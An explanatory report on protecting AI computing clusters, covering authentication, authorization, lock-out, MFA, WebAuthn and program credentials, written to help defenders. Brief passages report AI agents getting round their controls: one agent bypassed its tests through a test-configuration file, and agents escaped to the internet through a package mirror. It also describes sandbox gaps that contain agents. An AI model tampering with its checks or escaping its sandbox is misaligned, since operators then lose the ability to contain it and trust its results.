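# Securing computing clusters against AI intruders: authentication, authorization and lock-out

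## What a computing cluster protects, and from whom

A computing cluster is a group of computers connected by fast networks so that they work as one large machine. Clusters range from a handful of computers to tens of thousands. Scientists use them to run simulations, and AI companies use them to train models and serve the finished models to customers. Hundreds of people and far more programs may share one cluster, so its operator needs access control, which means checking who or what is making a request, deciding whether to allow it, and enforcing the decision.

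An AI company's most valuable asset in a cluster is usually its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model. In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, Lee (2025) adds that the training data and the model's integrity also need protection, since an intruder could bias the model's output. Outages are expensive too. Lee cites a five-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in 2021 that cost the company $34 million in revenue, although a fault in network devices caused it and no attacker was involved. The cluster's computing time is also worth stealing.

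### The parts of a cluster

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives a widely usable division of a cluster into four zones. Users enter through the access zone, the only one that connects directly to outside networks. It holds the login machines, the servers that move data in and out, and often a web portal. The computing zone contains the worker machines, which in an AI cluster have accelerators, the graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips that do the arithmetic of training. The storage zone keeps datasets, results and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a training program saves as it goes.

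The management zone runs the rest of the cluster. Its central program is the scheduler, commonly Slurm, which decides whose job runs on which workers and when. Many AI clusters use Kubernetes, a container orchestrator, instead of Slurm or alongside it. A container is a program packaged with the software it depends on, and Kubernetes starts, places and removes containers in units called pods. Containers on one machine normally share that machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. The management zone also holds the configuration database, the logs and the identity provider, which checks logins and issues tokens for the rest of the infrastructure.

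AI clusters usually also need a package mirror and a secrets store. A package mirror is an internal copy of public software libraries that lets machines install software without connecting to the internet. A secrets store keeps the passwords, keys and tokens that programs fetch while they run.

The management plane is the set of systems that start, configure and repair the machines, as opposed to the work that runs on them. Many servers carry a small controller that works independently of the main processor and operating system. An administrator, or anyone else who reaches this controller, can use it to switch a dead machine back on remotely or install a new operating system. Guo and colleagues therefore put these controllers on a dedicated network for administrators only, behind a gateway machine or another barrier with its own login. In May 2026, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) followed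 the map with guidance on 60 security controls, which they adapted from NIST's general catalogue for large clusters, including those used for AI training.

### One training job, from login to worker

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 64 GPUs in a cluster that runs Slurm. The researcher must pass two kinds of check. Authentication is checking that a person or program is who or what it claims to be, and authorization is deciding what that person or program may then do. A credential is whatever the researcher or a program presents to authenticate. Slurm's *Job Launch Design Guide* documents the middle steps between the researcher's request and the running job, but the first and last steps vary from site to site.

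1. The researcher connects to a login machine and proves their identity to the identity provider, typically with a password and a second factor such as a hardware key. This is authentication.
2. The login machine opens a session under the researcher's user ID. From then on the kernel compares that ID with the permissions on every file the session tries to open. This is authorization, and it happens thousands of times without anyone noticing.
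3. The researcher submits the job. The request goes to Slurm's central controller with a credential that carries the user ID and group ID. The controller has to know that a legitimate machine produced the credential, and it does so by means of a cryptographic key which, according to Slurm's *Authentication Plugins*, every host in the cluster shares. This is authentication again, though now one machine is vouching for a person to another.
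4. The controller runs any plugins that the site has installed, which may rewrite the request. It then tests whether the options are valid for this user: whether they may use this group of machines, and whether the request stays within their limits. This is authorization.
5. Once enough workers are free, the job asks to start its tasks. The controller answers with a digitally signed credential that names the resources those tasks may use.
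6. The launch command carries the signed credential to the first worker, where a Slurm program validates the signature and forwards the request to the other workers. Each worker also tests whether someone has cancelled the job since the controller signed. The first test is authentication, of the controller's decision this time, and the second is a small case of lock-out.
7. On each worker Slurm sets up a container for the tasks, switches to the researcher's user ID and starts the training program. The kernel resumes its file-by-file checks, now on the datasets and checkpoints in shared storage.
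8. The program may need a library from the package mirror, or a key from the secrets store. Each of those services should authenticate the program and look up what it may fetch.

On Kubernetes, the request goes to a single program, the API server. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server first sets up an encrypted connection, then tries its authentication methods (certificates, tokens and others) one after another until one succeeds. If none does, it rejects the request with error 401. After authentication, it checks the username, requested action and object against its policies. Approval from one authorization module is enough to proceed, but if every module refuses, the server returns error 403. Finally, the request passes through admission controllers, modules that can inspect and change its content, and any one of them can reject it.

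The running pod also needs an identity. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, Kubernetes by default gives every pod the credentials of a service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person. The credential is a bearer token, so whoever holds it can use it without further proof.

Lock-out is any measure that refuses further access. It can happen early on this route, when the identity provider freezes an account after too many wrong passwords, or late, when a worker rejects a cancelled job even though its signature is valid. The usual problem is delay. If an operator deletes a pod, the API server immediately stops accepting that pod's token, but a service that validates tokens without checking with the API server will keep accepting it until it expires.

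### The reference monitor

Around 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and no system on the market could keep them apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the reference monitor, which is still the standard for judging access control. Every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program has to pass through the monitor. The monitor checks each attempt against a table M, whose rows are subjects (users and programs) and whose columns are objects (files, devices and programs). Subject s may perform operation a on object o only if the cell M[s, o] contains a.

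Anderson required three things of the mechanism that does the comparing. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter is worthless. It must always be invoked, because any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and must meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements.

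The standard was hard to meet even then. Anderson's example was GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but it suspended that confinement whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf. If the operating system counted as the monitor at those times, the monitor contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. No known team of hired attackers had yet failed to break into a system, but Anderson thought that even a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown.

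No ordinary cluster today meets all three requirements, and operators are perhaps most casual about breaking the requirement that the check always happen. Kubernetes does not run admission controllers on read requests. Fast cluster networks let one machine read another's memory directly, which can bypass the kernel and its protections. Storage is worse because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the machines that mount a shared file system usually enforce its permissions themselves, so a rogue machine that manages to mount it controls all the data. They add that, depending on configuration, having root (the account with every permission) on one worker may amount to having root on every machine in the cluster.

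Amazon's engineers found two such gaps in a live system. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that supplies sandboxes, environments meant to confine the code that runs in them. Its users train AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Early versions of the service blocked outgoing traffic from some sandboxes but did not authenticate incoming requests, and in one check an unrelated pod ran commands inside them. In another check, all six pods whose label denied them internet access reached the internet anyway, because only a patched version of the software installed the rule that enforces the label. Sandman now requires a separate token for each sandbox and applies the label only when it also installs the rule.

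An agent that earns reward for passing tests may tamper with the controls placed on it. One of Amazon's earlier agents used a test-configuration file to bypass its tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, keeps the network limits in a privileged companion container that the agent cannot modify. Sandman sets its network rules from containers that run before the agent's container and hold permissions it lacks. Slurm's shared key gives weaker protection against tampering, because the same key creates and validates credentials and every host has a copy. An intruder who read the key on one worker could create valid credentials for any user.

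All of this depends on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of source code, though any one machine uses only part of them. Nobody has verified that code. One remedy is to give each sandbox a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, so that a much smaller piece of software separates the code inside from its neighbours. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes this arrangement for a model whose training and evaluation used over 100,000 sandboxes. Yan and colleagues kept the shared kernel because microVMs would have needed either direct use of the physical machines or one virtual machine inside another, and they do not claim to protect against a malicious neighbour.

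### Three places to start from

Anderson's panel thought that the defences of its day, which kept outsiders from breaking in, did not address the new danger of a "malicious user" with legitimate access. A modern cluster has to defend against attackers who start from three different positions.

The outsider has no credential and can reach only the access zone. It can try to guess or steal a password, hijack someone's session, or find a flaw in the login and web software. Authentication and lock-out are the main defenses against it.

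The account holder is an attacker with a valid account, either issued by the operator or stolen from its owner. Authentication does not stop this attacker, because the credential is valid. The remaining defenses are authorization, above all least privilege (giving each identity only the permissions its work needs), and noticing when the account behaves oddly and revoking it.

The workload is code that the cluster itself runs, so it never logs in. It starts on a worker with a network address inside the perimeter, a kernel it may share with other people's programs and, unless someone has changed the Kubernetes default, a service account token in its file system. The controls that matter are the sandbox's isolation, the service account's permissions, and egress control, which limits outbound connections.

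An AI agent in training or under test is a workload from the start, by design. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and earning rewards, needs an environment where the model can run commands and edit files. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) runs each agent as a standard Kubernetes Job on the user's own cluster to avoid the fees for renting such environments. Amazon's team moved to its training cluster after a hosted service had capped it at 1,000 simultaneous sessions. In two weeks of October 2026, Sandman created 3.1 million sandboxes there for 122 training runs, with up to 11,858 live at once. Code written by the model runs as root inside these sandboxes, on a shared kernel. Yan and colleagues place that code outside their trust boundary and give its pods no service account token, which seems right.

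OpenAI describes a similar environment in its research cluster. Each run has one container with a shell, Python, a browser, a package installer and access to an internal package mirror. OpenAI's agents escaped to the internet through that mirror in July 2026.

Attackers usually expand their initial access. An outsider who phishes a password gains an account holder's access, as does a workload that finds a token in a shared directory. A foothold is the first place inside a network from which an intruder can act. Privilege escalation is gaining permissions beyond those granted, and lateral movement is going from one compromised machine or account to others.

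### What an automated attacker changes

Human intruders could always take any of these positions. The first thing AI changes is the number of intruders. In one test, Sandman received a burst of 10,000 requests for sandboxes, and all 10,000 sandboxes were usable after 308 seconds. The test measured a training service rather than an attack, but an operator who can start 10,000 agents in about five minutes has to assume that a well-funded attacker can do something similar. Those agents could be running long before a response team that needs an hour to read an alert has reacted.

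The evidence on persistence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens (here the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, not credentials), and the institute saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model. Unlike a human attacker, who tires or gives up when stuck, a model can continue for as long as someone pays to run it.

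Attempting this attack with AI doesn't cost much. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, by the institute's figures, one attempt of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attempt can fail, but if each has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a budget of $1,000 gives about a 10% chance of getting in with 11 attempts at $85, and makes success nearly certain with 840 attempts at $1.19. This calculation probably overstates the cheaper model's chances, because its p is likely to be lower and because runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so they are not independent.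 Even so, defenders can no longer assume that a weakness is safe because few people would bother to try it a thousand times.

Estimates of an AI intruder's skill go out of date faster than those of its other properties. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on that range, and Opus 4.6, eighteen months later, completed 9.8. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that models complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. By May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models had exceeded that estimate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models looked for unreported flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6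 Sol, succeeded on between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither solved any in the top class, "Elite". AISI's simulated range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so its results give little evidence of how well models avoid detection. Operators must decide separately how skilled an attacker a given cluster must withstand, and RAND's scale of five security levels helps with that decision.

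More attempts help an intruder only if p in the formula is above zero, so they do nothing against a check that has no flaw and that nobody can bypass. A random 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about 10^22 years. An online login is even safer, because the server can limit how many guesses it answers. Like a human intruder, an AI needs a network path to the target and, once there, a credential or a flaw to use. Repeated attempts also leave many traces, provided that somebody keeps them. Sandman, despite its other precautions, kept no log of the requests its sandboxes received.

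## Authenticating people: passwords, second factors and hardware keys

An outsider's easiest way into a cluster is often to log in as an employee. How hard that is depends largely on which credentials the login page requires, and operators have four common choices.

Staff can reuse a password elsewhere, lose it in another company's breach or type it into the wrong page. A one-time code is a short number that arrives by text message (SMS) or comes from an app on the person's phone, and it soon expires. Push approval sends a prompt to the phone for the person to accept. In a stricter version, number matching, they must also enter a number that the login page displays. A passkey or hardware key proves the person's identity with a cryptographic signature, using a pair of standards called FIDO2. Browsers and websites implement one of the two, WebAuthn. A one-time code, push approval, passkey or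 hardware key can serve as a second factor on top of a password, which is called multifactor authentication (MFA). A passkey can also replace the password.

### What a second factor stops

Second factors have an excellent record, partly because most attacks are crude. The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* reports Microsoft's 2025 finding that more than 97% of identity attacks are password attacks, which guess passwords or reuse stolen ones. A control that stopped only these would block more than 97% of identity attacks. This helps explain the claim in Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) that MFA can block over 99% of them.

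*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence for workplace accounts. The researchers worked at Microsoft and studied its identity provider for organisations between April and September 2022. Specialists had reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it. Many victims never report a break-in, so the researchers scaled these counts up with a method from epidemiology. They used a random sample to estimate what fraction of all compromises the reviews had found, then divided the counts by that fraction. They estimated a compromise rate of 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without it, a reduction of 99.22%.

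That hundredfold gap depends heavily on π, the estimated share of compromises that were reviewed. The reviewers found only ten times as many compromised accounts without MFA as with it. The rest of the gap comes from the estimate that reviews covered about 2.6% of compromises among accounts with MFA and 0.2% among those without. Organisations that require MFA probably take other precautions too, which would further exaggerate its effect.

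A second measurement in the same paper is more direct and more useful to defenders who expect a determined attacker. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and that an attacker had demonstrably tried to enter with the password. MFA stopped 98.56% of those attempts. SMS codes failed in 1.66% of cases, app codes in 0.99% and push approvals in 0.97%. The study has no figure for hardware keys.

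In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) separated the attackers by skill. They used Google's records from early 2018, when a suspicious login triggered an extra challenge. The data included 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to people using phished passwords and 453 to attackers who targeted specific victims. An attempt counted as blocked if the attacker failed the challenge, skipped it or gave up.

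| Second factor | Bots blocked (Doerfler and colleagues) | Phishers blocked (Doerfler and colleagues) | Targeted attackers blocked (Doerfler and colleagues) | Failures with a leaked password (Meyer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS code | 100% | 96% | 76% | 1.66% |
| App code | 100% | 94% (± 7) | too few cases | 0.99% |
| Push approval | 100% | 99% | 90% | 0.97% |
| Hardware key | 100% (± 25) | 100% (± 28) | 2 of 2 | no figure |

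All of these methods stopped bots, but targeted attackers passed about one SMS challenge in four. Push approval did better than SMS, probably because Google's prompt showed the device and location behind the login, which could alert the victim. Hardware keys stopped every attack, but the 28-point margin of error implies only about a dozen phishing attempts, and a dozen failures in a row are compatible with a true attack success rate of around 20%. The main argument for hardware keys is therefore how they work.

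### One account in ten thousand

Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 would be compromised in a year with passwords alone. A second factor that removes 99% of the risk would reduce the expected number of compromises to one. If compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. Removing 99.9% of the risk would lower that chance to roughly 10%.

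A single stolen account may give an intruder the foothold they need in a cluster that holds model weights, whereas a bank that refunds its customers has nearly solved its problem once it cuts stolen accounts from 100 to one. An attacker who is choosing targets will also prefer an administrator's account to a random employee's. Someone with working passwords for 50 members of staff, facing the 1.44% average failure rate that Meyer and colleagues measured, would have about an even chance of getting into at least one account. An AI system can pursue all 50 at once, so the operator needs a method whose failures do not accumulate across accounts.

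### How a relay defeats codes and approvals

The Google data are from 2018 and the Microsoft data from 2022. Criminals have since made it cheap to steal a login as the user signs in. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes a phishing service that appeared in August 2023 and rented for as little as $120 for ten days. Its customers sent tens of millions of messages, which reached over 500,000 organisations a month.

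The service relayed traffic between the victim and the real login page. The victim typed a password into a convincing copy of the page, and the relay immediately passed it to the real site. When the real site asked for a second factor, the copy did the same. Once the victim entered the code or approved the prompt, the real site issued a session cookie, a secret that the browser sends with each later request to keep the user logged in. The relay kept this cookie, so the service's customer could use the account until someone revoked the session, even after a password change. This defeated SMS codes, app codes and push approvals, even with number matching.

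Microsoft and Europol disrupted the service in March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), messages linked to it fell from a monthly average of 15.1 million in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June, and no single successor reached a comparable size. Attackers still use the technique. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) analyses a mid-April campaign that relayed logins in the same way, using emails about a supposed code of conduct. Email phishing as a whole fell far less, from 2.7 billion attempts detected by Microsoft in April to 2.4 billion in June.

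An attacker can relay a one-time code because the code isn't tied to the site where the employee typed it. If an employee enters the code on a fake login page, the attacker's server can submit it to the real site, which will accept it. The only safeguard is the employee noticing the wrong web address every time.

### WebAuthn step by step

In WebAuthn, the browser checks the website's address. *Web Authentication* (2026), the specification from the web's main standards body, W3C, defines a registration procedure, which happens once per key, and an authentication procedure, which happens at every login. Both involve an authenticator, which is the hardware key, phone or laptop component that holds the secret.

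Take a laboratory whose login page is at login.lab.example. A new employee registers a key as follows.

1. The server sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, together with the domain the key is for, lab.example.
2. The browser checks that the page it is showing belongs to that domain and passes the request to the authenticator.
3. The employee touches the key, and may also have to enter a PIN or give a fingerprint.
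4. The authenticator creates a new pair of mathematically linked keys for this domain. It keeps the private key and returns the public one.
5. The server checks the challenge and the address in the reply, then stores the public key with the employee's account.

At each later login:

1. The server sends a fresh challenge, which should be at least 16 bytes long so that nobody can guess it.
2. The browser writes a short record C that contains the challenge and the address of the page that asked.
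3. After the employee's touch, the authenticator prepares its own data A, which include a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of the domain and a flag showing that somebody touched the key. It then computes the signature s = Sign(private key, A ∥ SHA-256(C)), where ∥ means "followed by" and SHA-256 is a standard hash function.
4. The server checks that C contains the challenge it just sent and an address it expects, that the hash in A matches its own domain, that the touch flag is set, and that the public key on file verifies s.

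Suppose the employee follows a link to a perfect copy of the page at lab-login.example, with a relay behind it. The relay can fetch a genuine challenge from the laboratory's server and pass it to the employee's browser. If the copy requests a signature for its own domain, the authenticator has no key for that domain. If it requests a signature for lab.example, the browser blocks the request because the page does not belong to lab.example. Even if a faulty authenticator ignored the domain and signed, C would contain the address lab-login.example and the server would reject the login. The relay cannot correct the address, since any change to C changes its hash and invalidates the signature. It also cannot save a signature for later, because the next login has a different challenge.

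A thief who copies the server's database gets only public keys, which cannot produce signatures. Software cannot copy the private key out of a well-made hardware key, so an AI intruder that works entirely over the network cannot steal it. An intruder in control of an employee's laptop still needs a person to touch the key for each signature, which prevents it from making thousands of signatures overnight, though it might trick the person into touching the key.

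WebAuthn's guarantees depend on secure registration, which W3C assumes. An attacker who can tamper with registration can substitute their own public key, and the server cannot detect the swap by requesting a signed statement of the authenticator's model. The guarantees also depend on a trustworthy browser. Malicious code running on the laboratory's own website can undo all the protection, because the address the browser checks is correct. The standard also allows authenticators that run entirely in software on an ordinary computer, and an intruder on that computer may be able to copy their keys.

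A passkey may stay on one device or synchronise across several through a cloud account. Synchronised passkeys resist relay attacks as well as device-bound ones and are hard to lose, but the cloud account also needs protecting, and it may be an employee's personal one. The authenticator's reply to the server includes a flag showing whether the passkey can be synchronised. The operator should accept only keys that cannot leave their device from anyone who administers a cluster.

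### Ways round a strong login

Logging in with a hardware key still produces a session cookie, which is an ordinary bearer token. Malicious software on the employee's laptop can copy it even after a secure login. Short sessions and asking for the key again before sensitive actions limit the damage. Device-bound sessions add further protection by requiring the browser to prove regularly that it still has a private key held in the laptop's security chip, so a cookie copied to another machine soon stops working. An intruder who stays on the laptop can still use the session from there. To end a stolen session, Microsoft advises resetting the password, revoking every active session and token, and checking for recently added authenticators, because attackers often register one of their own.

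Many systems let an employee add an authenticator after logging in with a weaker one. An attacker with only a stolen password might then register a hardware key and hold a stronger credential than the account's owner. The operator should require an existing strong key before accepting a new one. NIST's digital identity guidelines require a record of every authenticator attached to an account, including whether it resists phishing. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* recommends combining phishing-resistant MFA with control over enrolment.

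Weaker alternatives on the login page cause a similar problem. If the page offers a hardware key "or a text message", an attacker using a relay will ask for the text message. An account is only as secure as the weakest login method it accepts. Doerfler and colleagues found that, among Google's older fallback questions, asking for the last login location stopped only 10% of phishers and asking for a registered phone number stopped 26%. Researchers often reach a cluster's login machines through a command line rather than a browser, so a password that still works there cancels the benefit of requiring hardware keys on the web portal.

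Login systems offer fallback methods because people lose their phones and keys. Google (2019) reported that when it challenged users at random, 38% did not have their phone with them. Users who had chosen hardware keys did better, but they still completed only 67% of challenges at the first request. Nearly all the failures came from users skipping the challenge or giving up, and those who tried the key almost always succeeded. W3C recommends registering several keys per person. An operator can issue two, one to carry and one to lock away, and then turn off the weaker methods.

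Some attacks pass the address check by having the victim log in to the genuine site on the attacker's behalf. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) calls one such attack, device code phishing, "the next generation of credential theft". Device codes are meant for televisions and command-line tools that cannot show a login page. The tool displays a code, and the user enters it on the real site from another device. In the phishing version, the code comes from the attacker's tool, so a victim who enters it gives the attacker access, even on the correct site and with a hardware key. Cluster users may not find the request odd, because command-line software often uses such codes. Operators should disable this kind of login wherever they can and restrict it to known devices elsewhere.

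### Help desks, recovery and AI-assisted deception

An attacker who cannot get past the login can try to persuade someone to bypass it, for example by calling an employee and posing as the help desk. Microsoft measured malicious calls on Teams, its workplace chat and calling service. By the end of June 2026, weekly attempts were nearly ten times the mid-2025 level, and the last two weeks of June had the most on record. Most attackers posed as technical support, typically warning that the employee's account was about to lock. They hardly ever called at weekends. A growing share of the calls went unanswered or ended quickly, so successful calls probably rose less than attempts.

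An attacker can also pose as an employee who has lost a key and ask the help desk for a new one. This is the more serious threat to an operator with strong logins, because the help desk can replace any authenticator. Asking callers personal questions is a poor defence. In the study by Doerfler and colleagues, account owners who tried a security question during account recovery got it right only 38% of the time, while phishers who tried one at login got it right 22% of the time. An AI system that has read a stolen mailbox may well answer such questions more accurately than the owner.

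It is harder to establish how much AI has already improved these deceptions. Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026) finds that AI is changing the speed, scale and personalisation of phishing and impersonation, and that synthetic content is making genuine communication harder to trust. But its figures for Teams count calls and do not separate cloned voices from human ones, so they cannot show how much a cloned voice raises the chance of success.

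Attackers can send fraudulent email at scale without a language model. On 1 June 2026 one attacker used a script to email more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The script filled in executives' names, and the messages contained no malicious link, only a request for a reply. Between 87% and 92% of first messages in this kind of fraud are similarly bland, such as "Are you at your desk?" Holding a plausible conversation with each person who answers takes more work. A language model can do that with thousands of people at once, and a cloned voice lets it continue by phone. AI probably makes the largest difference at this stage, because it lets attackers give ordinary employees the patient, individual attention that only valuable targets used to receive.

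Better deception helps an attacker get past codes and push approvals, which rely on a person noticing that something is wrong. It does not help against WebAuthn's address check, because the browser compares two addresses however convincing the email was. An attacker with a fluent model will therefore concentrate on persuading people to approve a device code, run a harmful command on their own laptop, or issue a replacement key.

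The help desk is the easiest of these to fix, because its staff don't need to judge voices. A laboratory can refuse to issue new authenticators for cluster accounts by phone, chat or video, and require employees to appear in person with identification or log in with a second registered key. Remote staff can go to another office, where a colleague who knows them confirms who they are. The rule has to cover executives and emergencies too, because an impostor would pose as an executive or claim an emergency. The rule adds little work. If one in twenty of a laboratory's 500 cluster users loses a key each year, the help desk has 25 replacements to make, and most of those people will still have their spare key.

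## Authenticating programs: keys, tokens and certificates

Most logins in a cluster happen with nobody present. Suppose the researcher's 64-GPU job runs on eight workers, each with a Slurm program, a storage client, a monitoring program and the training program. One person has logged in, but 32 programs must now authenticate, often many times an hour. Backups, software builds and the systems that serve models to customers also authenticate, without anyone logging in first. A hardware key doesn't help these programs, because nobody is there to touch it. A program has to keep its credential somewhere it can read, and an intruder who takes over the program can usually read it too.

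### The main kinds of credential

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a service issues and a program sends with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests a service accepts from programs.) The service looks up the string to find the account it belongs to. Most API keys work until somebody revokes them.

SSH, or Secure Shell, is the usual way to reach a cluster's command line, both for people and for scripts that copy data or submit jobs. The user generates a pair of keys, copies the public key to every machine they want to reach and keeps the private key in a file. Each login requires a new signature made with the private key, as in WebAuthn. A passphrase can encrypt the private key file, but the standard key-generation program accepts an empty passphrase. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*,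 points out that an administrator cannot tell whether a user's private key has a passphrase, or even which computer it is on. According to *SSH-Passkeys* (2025), 90% of organisations have no inventory of their SSH keys.

Certificates make keys easier to track. A certificate ties a public key to a name and an expiry date, and a certificate authority signs it. A machine that trusts the authority doesn't need a copy of each user's key, and access lapses unless the authority renews the certificate. SSH supports certificates, and two programs can also exchange them when they open an encrypted connection, which is known as mutual TLS.

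Kerberos, common in universities and Windows networks, uses tickets. A program proves to a central server that it knows its own secret key and receives a ticket for, say, the storage service, together with a temporary session key. The ticket contains a copy of the session key and is encrypted so that only the storage service can read it. The program sends the service the ticket and a timestamp encrypted with the session key, which shows that it is the rightful holder. Tickets typically last for hours, so a job that waits three days in a queue can outlast its ticket. Sites either build a way to renew tickets or leave the program's long-lived secret key on disk, where an intruder can copy it.

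### Signed tokens and the checks on them

The identity provider can also vouch for a program in writing. The usual format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defined for the internet's main standards body. Kubernetes uses it for the tokens it gives to pods. A signed JWT has three parts, separated by full stops:

- The header names the signing algorithm and often the key.
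- The payload contains claims, which are named pieces of information. For a program that loads training data they might be the issuer (id.lab.example), the subject (data-loader), the audience (storage.lab.example) and the expiry time.
- The signature is s = Sign(k, header ∥ "." ∥ payload), where k is the identity provider's signing key.

The first two parts are encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who holds the token can read them. Nobody without k can change them and still have a valid signature. The storage service should make four checks before it accepts the token.

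1. **Signature.** It verifies s with an algorithm that it has chosen in advance. Some libraries took the algorithm from the token's own header, and the standard permits the value "none", meaning no signature. Attackers could therefore write their own tokens. According to Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, some programs that blocked "none" still accepted "noNE". Their draft tells libraries to use only algorithms on an approved list.
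2. **Issuer.** It confirms that the verifying key belongs to the named issuer and that this issuer may vouch for this kind of user. Attackers with a stolen signing key once read US government email because the mail service accepted a key meant for a different environment.
3. **Audience.** It looks for its own name. Without this check, a compromised logging service could take a token that the data loader had sent to it and use it to read from storage.
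4. **Expiry.** It rejects the token at or after the expiry time, perhaps with a few minutes' leeway for clocks that disagree.

"JSON Web Token (JWT)" (Jones et al.) makes the issuer, audience and expiry claims optional, so a token that never expires and works on every service can still meet the standard. A cluster operator has to require these claims and test that each service rejects any token in which one of them is wrong. A service that skips the audience check still works in normal use, so the omission can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

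The receiver of a signed token can make all four checks without contacting the identity provider, which matters when thousands of workers start at once. But signed tokens are hard to revoke, as Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) explain in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, draft guidance for NIST. Alternatively, every service can consult a central server about each session. The server can end a session at once, but this approach works less well for large or scattered systems.

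### Bearer and bound credentials

API keys and ordinary JWTs are bearer tokens. A program has to send the whole credential to use it, so it can leak from a log, an error message or the service that receives it. A bound credential works only with a private key that the program never sends, so someone who finds the credential in a log cannot use it. SSH key pairs and certificates work this way. A JWT can too, if the issuer includes a fingerprint of the program's public key in the claims and the receiver requires a fresh signature from the matching private key.

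Kubernetes calls its pod tokens "bound" because each token's validity depends on a particular pod, but anyone who copies a token can still use it while it remains valid.

Binding a token to a private key helps only if the key cannot leave the machine. If the key is stored in an ordinary file, an intruder on the machine can copy it along with the token. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents this, as it does for device-bound browser sessions.

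### The 2020 supercomputer intrusions

In May 2020 attackers used stolen SSH credentials to move through academic supercomputers across Europe. A warning from the Jülich centre in Germany reached the operators of ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, through two national branches of the manufacturer Cray. ARCHER went offline on 11 May. The next day staff at the University of Bath found that an account involved in the attack also had access to their own cluster, Balena, and by the afternoon of 13 May they had concluded that Balena was compromised. Davenport, who led Bath's response, thinks the attackers probably entered Britain through ARCHER.

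Researchers tend to have accounts at several centres, and their SSH files made the next target easy for attackers to find. One file lists the machines a user has connected to, and another may record the username and key for each. Davenport calls the two files "the answer to a villain's prayer". In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the director of the Leibniz supercomputing centre near Munich also described attackers jumping from local computers to the supercomputer and then from centre to centre.

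Investigators only partly established how the attackers got the credentials. A European response team found tampered SSH programs at some but not all victims, according to *Supercomputer Sites Still Struggling After Attacks*, an article from Duo, which sells login security. According to a later Duo article, the Leibniz centre blamed private keys with empty passphrases on outside systems, combined with a software flaw that gave a logged-in user administrator rights. In 2026 Davenport still did not know what that flaw was, but thought it had been a zero-day, meaning that it was exploited before the software's maker knew of it or had a fix.

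The motive is also unclear. The response team described one group that mined cryptocurrency, but the University of Edinburgh, which ran ARCHER, told reporters that its incident had nothing to do with mining, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020).

ARCHER returned on 21 May after its operators had reset every password and SSH key, and now required both at login. The Leibniz centre told users to set passphrases on their keys. These measures help against someone who copies a key file, but do little against a tampered SSH program, which can record the passphrase and password as the user types them. A key held in hardware would have resisted both attacks, and OpenSSH, the most common version of SSH, supports FIDO hardware keys. Administrators can at least find the unprotected keys that users store on the cluster. Lafayette's *Monitoring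 HPC Systems Against Compromised SSH* describes a program that tests more than 3,000 accounts for empty passphrases in under 1.5 seconds.

British supercomputer staff discussed second factors two weeks after the attack. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record the argument that second factors would stop a compromise from spreading between systems, and the worry that they would "stymie research". Workflow tools and large data transfers log in repeatedly with nobody there to approve a prompt. The options staff listed included running such tools inside the cluster's perimeter and using SSH certificates. A person could obtain a certificate with a second factor in the morning, and their scripts could use it for the rest of the day.

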